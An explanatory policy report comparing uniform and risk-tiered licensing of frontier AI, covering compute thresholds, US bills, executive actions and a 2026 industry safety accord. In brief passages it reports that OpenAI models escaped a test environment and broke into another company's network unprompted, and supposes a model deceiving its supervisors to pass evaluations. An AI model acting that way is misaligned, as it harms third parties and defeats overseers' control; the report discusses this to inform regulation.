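# Uniform and risk-tiered requirements in frontier AI licensing

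## What uniform and tiered licensing mean

Frontier AI licensing requires a developer to get official permission, called a licence, before training, using or releasing one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A licensee is a developer that holds a licence or has to obtain one. Many US legal texts define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and set the threshold at 10^26. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, prefers in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* to define a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, so the frontier moves as models improve.

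A uniform licensing regime imposes the same duties on every licensee. A tiered regime imposes heavier duties as assessed risk rises, and a tier is a class of licensees or models subject to the same duties. A trigger is the measurement that places a developer or model in a tier, such as training compute, annual revenue, or the result of a capability evaluation. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can help someone cause serious harm.

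### What a licence adds to disclosure and liability

Disclosure duties require a developer to tell the public or the government what it is doing. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the usual ones. The developer publishes a safety framework, which explains how it evaluates and handles catastrophic risks, and a model card with each release, which covers the model's capabilities, limits and test results. It also reports critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A developer can do all of this and still take few precautions. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's disclosure law by publishing a cursory, general framework, and the law offers no realistic way to demand a better one.

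Audits are of limited help. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from two members of the US House of Representatives, a regulator could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor. Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if the auditor judged the developer's precautions inadequate.

Liability gives developers a reason to take care because they may have to pay for harm they cause. But courts act after the harm, someone has to prove who caused it, and no company can pay more than it owns, which is a serious limit when the harm is a catastrophe. Bullock also expects auditors who depend on AI companies' fees to compete to cause the least trouble, with little except the uncertain threat of a lawsuit to stop companies from choosing the most accommodating one.

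A developer that needs a licence may not go ahead until it has shown that it meets the conditions. The regulator does not have to wait for harm, or prove it, before acting. It can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it, or withdraw it later. Every condition therefore matters more, because a developer that cannot meet one has to stop.

### Licensing a developer and approving a model

A government can license a company or approve individual products. Bank supervisors license a bank and then monitor its conduct, whereas drug regulators approve each medicine separately. Bullock reports that senior Trump administration officials considered requiring approval of each frontier AI model before release, as with drugs.

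The choice affects what the regulator can see. According to a letter from five senators that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. A developer licence could have covered that test, because its conditions can extend to training and internal use, whereas an approval required only for release would not have. But a licence that a developer already holds contains no judgement about its next model, which may be far more dangerous than its last even if the company has sound procedures and a clean record.

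Tiers can sort either developers or models, and a regime that sorts models may put two products of one company under different duties.

Licensing can also apply to auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would license independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess developers' safety practices. Developers would need an auditor but wouldn't need permission to operate.

### Security, governance and assurance requirements

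Security requirements oblige a company to protect models and systems. Governance requirements assign responsibility inside the company and settle who decides on risk. Assurance requirements oblige the company to show outsiders that it is managing its risks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains an example of each. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its terms. The accord is a voluntary pledge, but a licence could make terms like these compulsory.

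| Requirement | A duty in the accord | Date the companies have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Controls to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Governance | An independent board committee that receives reports and sees that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |
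| Assurance | An external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |

The companies also promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of December. The dates came out of a meeting on 3 December between the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and the White House's AI task force, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that President Trump announced it in October, with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at its head. The name follows an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

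Hiring an auditor does not mean that an audit has been completed. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline.

### The scope line and the tiers

The scope line is the test that determines whether a regime covers a developer or model. Tiers determine how much the regime requires of those it covers.

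A uniform regime still divides developers into two classes, the regulated and the unregulated. For example, if the threshold is 10^26 training operations, Developer A, which trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26, has no duties under the regime. Developer B uses 1.1 × 10^26 and must meet every requirement. Developer C uses 50 × 10^26 and must meet the same requirements as B. The gap of about a fifth between A and B determines whether the rules apply, but the 45-fold gap between B and C has no effect on what they require.

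Let x be whatever the regulator measures and s the scope line. Under a uniform regime, there are no duties when x < s and a fixed bundle of duties D when x ≥ s. A tiered regime adds further steps above s, with a heavier bundle at each. Uniform licensing is the case with a single step, so the dispute over the two designs is about how many steps to have, which is a separate choice from what x should measure.

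Separating the two choices helps in assessing a common objection to tiers, that they make licensing depend on capability evaluations again. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no tiers, but its scope depends entirely on evaluation. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". By contrast, a regime with five tiers based on compute or revenue could sort every licensee without testing any models. The objection therefore applies to tiers whose triggers are meant to track danger more closely than compute or revenue can, which are also the tiers with the best claim to be based on risk.

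The September accord has the simplest scope rule of all, since it covers only the companies that signed it. Nvidia, a chip company, and Anthropic, a model developer, accepted the same four layers of controls. Microsoft, which the Center for American Progress counts among the companies developing frontier models, did not sign and accepted none of them.

### US practice in December 2026

No federal statute requires a licence to train or release an AI model. Members of Congress have introduced several bills, including the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, but Congress has passed none of them. A few states have disclosure laws. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Even so,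 federal officials have intervened in releases case by case since June.

The first intervention targeted Anthropic, which had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the company to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the senators, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and had to disable both models worldwide within hours. The department restored some access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after private negotiations. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

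OpenAI came next. On 25 June Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. The government had never before asked this of an American developer ahead of a launch. OpenAI complied the next day, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran further tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had agreed to a broad release (*Scoop*, 2026), which followed on 9 July.

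A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership, Fortune (2026) reported.

The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. It concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime, but argues that a request carries a threat when it arrives two weeks after the government has forced a competitor's models off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion by 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and Bullock uses the same phrase. The label describes OpenAI's position better than the official denial does, since the company held back a finished product that it wanted to sell, but it does not describe a legal duty. Just Security argued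 that courts would quickly block a permit requirement without a statute behind it, so the present practice depends on companies' willingness to cooperate. In October, Google gave the government early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model and described this as voluntary, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News).

The rules of this practice are secret. The administration finalised its review framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, still listed the models the framework covers among the things nobody outside knew. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the practice is uniform or tiered. The Center worries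 that such discretion invites abuse, for instance if an administration clears one company's model and holds back a competitor's. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which added to the worry about who does the testing. The five senators asked for published criteria that would give developers with comparable capabilities "consistent, risk-based treatment".

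### What each side claims

Supporters of tiers argue that they direct effort to the licensees that pose the most risk, which matters because risk is uneven and supervision is scarce. Bullock argues that a government cannot build the expertise for complex technical regulation in days or even months, so for some years few people will be able to inspect a frontier developer. A uniform regime has to set one level of duty for everyone. A level strict enough for the most dangerous licensee imposes costs on the rest that add little safety, while a level the rest can bear is too lenient for the most dangerous one.

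The GPT-5.6 release shows the difference on a small scale. OpenAI released three models. Sol was the flagship, Terra was roughly as capable as the earlier GPT-5.5, and Luna was the cheapest. OpenAI matched its safeguards to each model's capabilities, a form of tiering within one company. The limited preview was uniform and held back all three. OpenAI complained that the process kept useful tools from customers, including people who defend computer networks. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but its complaint is harder to dismiss for Terra and Luna than for Sol.

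Critics reply that tiers are only as good as the measurement that assigns them. A wrong measurement can put a harmless model in a heavy tier (over-classification), which wastes money and time. It can also put a dangerous model in a light tier (under-classification), so the regulator applies lighter requirements where it most needs strict ones. OpenAI's tests of Sol show how much can depend on a single result. The model stayed below the company's "Cyber Critical" threshold because, in trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and building blocks for attacks but did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. OpenAI added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for adding stronger safeguards and a phased release.

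In a hypothetical example, a regulator has 1,000 inspection days a year for ten licensees, one of which has a dangerous flaw. Under uniform rules, each licensee gets 100 days. Under tiered rules, the licensee measured as most dangerous gets 550 days and the other nine get 50 each. If the flaw takes 300 days to find, inspectors always miss it under uniform rules, but find it under tiered rules if the measurement identified the right licensee. If it takes 80 days, they always find it under uniform rules, but miss it under tiered rules if the measurement was wrong. If it takes 40 days, they find it under either system. The dispute is therefore partly about how accurate the measurement is, and partly about whether licensees in the lightest tier get enough scrutiny to catch a danger that the measurement missed.

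## One set of requirements for every licensee

Under a uniform regime, the regulator sorts developers only once, by whether they need a license, so it cannot mistakenly place a dangerous developer in a lighter tier.

### How a uniform licence works

The process has four steps.

1. The developer checks whether its model is above the scope line.
2. If it is, the developer applies to the regulator, before training, before release or at both points. Every applicant supplies the same information.
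3. The applicant shows that it meets a single list of security, governance and assurance requirements.
4. The regulator grants or refuses the licence by a single standard.

A rule with the same wording for every licensee can still require much more work from some than from others. For example, a rule might require developers to make sure that their models give no serious help to someone building a biological weapon. If a model has little ability in biology, a few days of testing may be enough to show this, but a developer whose model has expert-level ability may need months of work on safeguards. The burden of this rule rises with the danger of the model, much as a tiered rule's would. By contrast, a rule against any arrangement that lets one employee copy a model's weights takes about the same effort to follow whatever the model can do.

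Licensing decisions can also undo the uniformity. If the regulator may attach conditions to individual licences or choose which applications to examine closely, it can treat two licensees with identical duties very differently. Four bills from the past two years come close to the uniform design, and none of them rules out such discretion.

### The 2024 Senate bill

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the US Senate that December. The bill would cover a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, users in the United States have access to it, and it is either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations. At least every two years, the Commerce Secretary would send Congress any recommended changes to this definition,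 based on what models could do by then.

The bill died without becoming law, and AGORA's copy (2024), in an archive of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. It is still the clearest example of uniform duties. Every covered developer would have had to:

- protect model weights and other sensitive information to a government cybersecurity standard;
- follow government standards for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws) and for reducing risks during training;
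- report on how it was carrying out both;
- run a government-designed evaluation before release and send in the results.

The evaluation would have compared what a person could do to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat with and without the model. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed the test, and the developer would have run it. The under secretary in charge could then have opened a review and prohibited the release if the developer had not reduced those risks enough.

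The bill gave the regulator a veto, which is weaker than a licensing requirement. It only forbade releasing a model if the regulator had already refused its release. Knowingly releasing a refused model carried up to ten years in prison.

The office had 90 days from accepting the developer's notice to complete its review, and five more to announce the result. A developer that lost could ask for a second review on the same timetable and could also appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who had 90 days to decide. A developer that used every step in turn could wait 280 days, plus the time it took to prepare its requests. For comparison, OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days.

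None of the bill's duties varied with a developer's size or a model's assessed danger. The evaluation was the same for every covered model, and the maximum fine was $1 million a day for every company. The operative sections gave new entrants no relief, although the opening sections declared that new requirements should not bar them.

The reviews, however, were discretionary. Under the bill, the under secretary "may" open one, so the office could have spent three months reviewing one company's model and let a competitor's through without a review. The bill left it to later regulations to set any criteria for choosing which models to review.

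### The bills of 2025 and 2026

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would move the testing into government. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. The Department of Energy would run the programme, which would be mandatory for every developer over a compute threshold. The work that follows would still depend on the model, since a model found to be dangerous is likely to need more safeguards.

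Two further proposals came out in December 2026. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the two proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. Both would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

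Based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison, only MONITOR of the four can be called a full licensing regime. It would require advanced models to get approval before release, and independent verification organizations would test them. Hashim writes that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But requiring approval doesn't mean the regulator would apply the same standard to every model, and the comparison describes the bill's powers but not which models it would cover.

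Schiff's earlier writing doesn't settle the question either. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law to make this "a requirement of all companies". Under such a law, no company could opt out as Microsoft could with the September accord, but monitors could still examine some companies much more closely than others.

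The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government-set safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors' outline also included safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs's office.

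Some of the draft's other powers could be applied differently to different companies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to keep "specified levels" of human oversight. The wording that Hashim and colleagues quote does not require the center to set the same bound or level for every company. Jacobs describes the draft's emergency authority as "targeted", for use against models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

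The timing would add to the unevenness. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The government could therefore halt individual models before common standards took effect, which is similar to how it treated Anthropic in June.

Neither bill overrides stronger state laws, so companies could face different state duties even if their federal duties were identical. The FRONTIER Act, the other major frontier AI bill now in Congress, takes size into account in setting its scope, using compute, revenue and expenditure thresholds that the regulator could raise, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

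### Which duties depend on evaluations

A uniform regime needs capability evaluations only if some of its duties depend on what a model can do. An inspector can check whether a developer has secured its model weights or appointed a safety officer without knowing what the model can do. But an inspector deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know its capabilities, even if every licensee must meet the same standard.

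Some duties fall in between. A developer that must run a test and report the score complies by doing so properly, even if the test is a poor one. The duty requires an evaluation to exist, but the evaluation's accuracy affects only how much the duty achieves.

| Duty | Bill | What an inspector has to establish | Role of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | 2024 bill | Whether the required controls are in place | None |
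| Report safety incidents | SAFE AI Act | Whether an incident happened and the company reported it | None |
| Keep a set level of human oversight | SAFE AI Act | Which decisions people make or check | None |
| Stay within a limit on development inputs | SAFE AI Act | How much the company used | None |
| Run a set evaluation and send in the results | 2024 bill | Whether the company ran the test properly | A test must exist |
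| Submit a model for government testing | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Whether the company handed over the model | A test must exist |
| Stay within a limit on capability growth | SAFE AI Act | How capable successive models are | The result must be accurate |
| Reduce weapons and cyber risks enough to avoid a ban | 2024 bill | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The result must be accurate |
| Get approval before release | MONITOR Act | Whether the model is safe enough | The result must be accurate |
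| Meet safety standards before deployment | SAFE AI Act | Whether the model meets them | The result must be accurate |

The SAFE AI Act's power to set bounds appears twice because it covers both a project's inputs, such as computing power, and the growth of capabilities. A regulator can count inputs, but to limit capability growth it has to measure capabilities repeatedly and trust the measurements.

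The red-teaming standards in the 2024 bill are hard to classify. An inspector could check that a developer had followed the required practices, but those practices are tests, and what the developer does next depends on the results. Liability under the SAFE AI Act requires no prior evaluation, because a court would look at what a model had done.

The 2024 bill contained few governance requirements. It did not require a responsible officer or a board committee of the kind that the September accord promises, although such duties are among the easiest to impose on every licensee without testing anything. The bill's deadlines also reflect its priorities, giving the Commerce Department a year to design the evaluation but setting no date for the cybersecurity standards.

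Even a pure security duty involves some judgement about danger, because someone has to decide how strong the security should be. Measures that would stop a careless employee won't stop a foreign intelligence service. But the regulator can make that judgement once for all models above the threshold, erring on the side of caution, and the duty can apply without a new, accurate assessment of each model.

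All four bills require a finished model to be tested before release. Anyone who rejects tiers because they bring evaluations back into licensing therefore has the same objection to these bills, whether or not they have tiers. More depends on the result when an evaluation also assigns security tiers. If an evaluation had missed a dangerous capability under the 2024 bill, the model might have reached the public, but the developer would still have had to protect its weights. Under a tiered regime, the same mistake could also have loosened the security requirements.

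### The case for uniform duties

The best argument for uniform requirements is that a model's weights can be stolen before anyone has finished testing what the model can do. Suppose a developer finishes training on 1 March and evaluators report a dangerous capability on 1 May. If that result moves the developer into a stricter tier, and the stronger security takes four months to install, the weights are underprotected until September. A thief could copy them in that time, and the regulator would have no way to recall the copies. A developer required to install the security before training would not have this gap.

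Testing itself can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models escaped during a test in July, so a rule that required stronger containment only after a worrying result would have taken effect too late.

A security duty also protects against dangers that nobody thought to test for. The 2024 bill barred the Commerce Department from requiring evaluations for any risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A model that was good at deceiving its supervisors could have passed every permitted evaluation. Controls on who could copy its weights, or on which outside systems it could reach, would still have limited what it could do.

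The 2024 bill may not have had this advantage. Its definition of a developer included anyone taking steps to start a training run, which suggests that the security duty applied from the beginning. But the bill covered only models accessible to users in the United States, and a model still in training may have no users. Regulators would have had to reconcile the two clauses. A statute meant to protect weights early should specify that its duties start with training.

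Uniform requirements also leave less room for error and gaming. Four tiers above the scope line create three further boundaries where a developer can gain by stopping a training run just short of a threshold or choosing tests on which its model does badly. Under a uniform regime, it can exploit only the scope line. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), there are roughly five frontier labs. If all five are far above the line, none can avoid the requirements by slightly shrinking a training run. A smaller developer near the line still has a reason to stay under it, and a stronger one than in a tiered regime, because crossing it triggers the full set of duties at once.

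Enforcement is also simpler. The regulator writes one rulebook and doesn't have to defend each company's tier in court. Inspectors can compare how different companies meet the same requirement and apply what they learn at one company to the next. This matters for a small agency. The 2024 bill authorised $50 million for its office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules.

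Testing is still the hardest part of the work under uniform duties. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the agency can enforce a testing requirement only to the extent that it has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that, with so few labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry of assessors. If the agency falls behind, it can still enforce the duties that don't require capability tests.

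Regulators can apply uniform requirements and still inspect some licensees more than others. A regulator could require the same security from ten licensees and spend half its inspection days on the one that worries it most. The 2024 bill allowed for something like this by making reviews optional. This partly answers the complaint that uniform rules waste scarce supervision, but it also brings back risk assessment in a less visible form. A company can challenge a published tier, but it may never learn why its model got a 90-day review and a rival's got none.

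The argument about competition has the same weakness. If two companies sell similar models and one is put in a lighter tier, that company saves money and may reach customers months earlier. Identical duties remove that advantage in theory, and they keep a careful company from losing out to one that declined to sign a voluntary pledge. But optional reviews can restore the advantage, since a company that waits 95 days for clearance is worse off than a competitor that nobody reviews. The same duties also take a larger share of a small developer's budget.

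Public demands for strict rules don't necessarily favour a single set of requirements. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate whose signatories include Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. They objected that companies write their own rules, and asked the government to set binding standards and require independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. A government could meet those demands with one standard for all licensees or with several.

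Uniform requirements are also easier to defend while the licensees are similar. Five companies with models of similar strength can reasonably share one demanding standard, but a fixed compute threshold will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, including some whose models are well behind the best. The 2024 bill allowed the Commerce Department only to recommend that Congress change the threshold, not to change it itself.

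## Tiers set by training compute, and how they go out of date

Training compute is the usual trigger in frontier AI law, but a fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. As training methods improve, developers can reach a dangerous capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. Training budgets also keep growing, so models that are no longer near the frontier end up above the threshold.

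### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. It can calculate the figure from the model's design by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data and then by six. A model with 1 trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations. The developer can also calculate the figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the run. If 50,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 60 days, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26. An auditor with access to the design documents and the data centre's logs can do both calculations and compare the results.

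When tiers are set by training compute, a regulator can assign a developer to a tier before the model exists, so the tier's security duties can apply from the first day of training. Capability evaluations can't be used this early because they require an existing model.

Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk and its training compute a still weaker one, though relatively easy to measure. For that reason, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the threshold as a way to pre-select models, which then face capability evaluations, reporting duties and incident monitoring. Catching some harmless models is acceptable because the later evaluation can release them, but a dangerous model that the threshold misses would not reach that evaluation.

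Outsiders have trouble checking how much compute a developer used to train a model. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and developers increasingly withhold dataset sizes and the number of weights, which can be used together to estimate training compute. A regulator that relies on compute therefore needs the power to demand developers' records.

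### Where the figures come from

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the same threshold also appears in the 2024 Senate bill, in California's disclosure law, SB 53, and in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. When the Biden administration chose the threshold, no known model had been trained with that much compute, so the duties would first apply to the next generation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* still found no known model above it in early 2025.

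The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission said in December 2023 that this captured the most advanced models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Both figures therefore reflect the frontier in 2023, not a finding that models become dangerous at that level of compute.

The EU figure separates two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, such as documentation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate the model and assess and reduce its risks. The US figures mostly determine whether a law applies at all. In the FRONTIER Act, for example, the heavier tiers depend on revenue and spending.

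California's 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, added a cost test. The bill covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the cost test would protect startups, since cheaper chips would eventually bring 10^26 operations within their reach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that rules aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

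### Capability gets cheaper

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites a related objection from the researcher Sara Hooker that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. How soon they do depends on how fast training methods improve.

Suppose a capability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, takes T operations to reach today, and better methods divide that requirement by g each year. After t years, the capability takes T/g^t operations. If T is 10^26 and g is 3, the requirement after three years is 10^26/27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. A model trained with that much compute would have the capability but be far below the US line and also below the EU line.

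The requirement falls from T to a lower level L in ln(T/L)/ln(g) years. The table starts from 10^26 and uses the range of researchers' estimates for g.

| g, the yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
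| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 50 | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The usual estimate is that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this figure to calculate that a model which needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

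In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as C = k log F + b, where log is the natural logarithm, k is how much capability rises per unit of log F, and b is the quality of the training method. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, since Meta trained each family with one recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant, log F therefore has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means dividing the compute by about 6.

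The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because of k. Each family had only four models, and the three families separately give yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. The threshold would never go out of date at a factor of 1, but would be badly out of date within a year at a factor of 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

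A legislature could write a schedule into the law that cuts the threshold by a fixed percentage each year, but these numbers are too uncertain a basis for choosing the percentage. They do support frequent reviews, because at a g of 3 to 6, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in roughly one to two years.

#### Whether the gains depend on scale

The formula also assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small models, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform equally well. Their experiments and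 other researchers' results accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

Most of the difference seems to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. The researchers' main example is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers needed about an eighth of the compute LSTMs did to reach a low level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. The researchers extrapolate that this switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

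If this pattern continues, g will shrink as the compute needed for a capability falls, and the capability will stay near the threshold for longer than the formula predicts. The developers with the most compute, who are probably regulated already, will gain the most from new methods. Both effects would make compute a better trigger than the simple derivation implies.

However, the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million weights, far fewer than any model that would worry a regulator. Frontier developers also made both big changes years ago, so the result is weak evidence about whether the next improvement will favour large runs. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for an effect of scale and assumed there was none. Neither study measures g between 10^24 and 10^26, the range that matters most for the US threshold.

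#### Cost thresholds

A cost threshold also goes out of date as hardware gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If g is 3, the cost of training a model to a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.7 million in three years.

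SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds, so cheaper hardware would also have exempted models that stayed above the compute threshold. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $130 million when the law takes effect, $100 million a year later, and $77 million the year after that. After the first year, the cost would no longer exceed the $100 million threshold, and by the second a developer could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without being covered. This would protect startups, as Wiener intended, but the exemption would apply regardless of how dangerous the model was.

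### More models cross the line

The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, the largest training run three years from now would use 125 times as much compute as a threshold set at the level of today's largest run.

The number of models above a given compute threshold has grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found that developers trained two models with more than 10^23 operations in 2020 and released over 40 in 2023. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first known model above 10^25, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Because developers often don't publish how much compute they used, Epoch AI also searches benchmark leaderboards for models that score as well as the weakest ones known to be above 10^25.

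xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how many would follow. The researchers projected the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and the length of runs, then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below it much as in the past.

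| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The scenarios differ mostly in how much developers invest and how many of them train very large models. The largest computing cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario and about $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

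The forecast covers only models that Epoch AI considers notable, and it counts a base model and the versions developed from it as one model. A law that treats each version as a separate model would cover more models. The number of licensees would grow more slowly than the number of models, because one developer can release several.

Most of the models caught in this way would be well behind the frontier. In the median scenario, only about 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Under a uniform regime with a fixed threshold, developers of all the other models above the threshold would have the same duties as developers of those 11. This is the strongest evidence in the compute figures that uniform rules eventually overburden developers who pose little risk. But a model behind the frontier isn't necessarily safe, since one that could help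 build a biological weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2030.

The two kinds of drift call for opposite corrections, so a single threshold can't correct for both. A regulator worried about a particular capability should lower the threshold as that capability takes less compute to achieve. A regulator worried about new capabilities in the largest models, or one with too few inspectors, should raise it as training runs grow. The Center for American Progress's moving definition of a frontier model keeps up with the frontier but stops covering older models that may still be dangerous.

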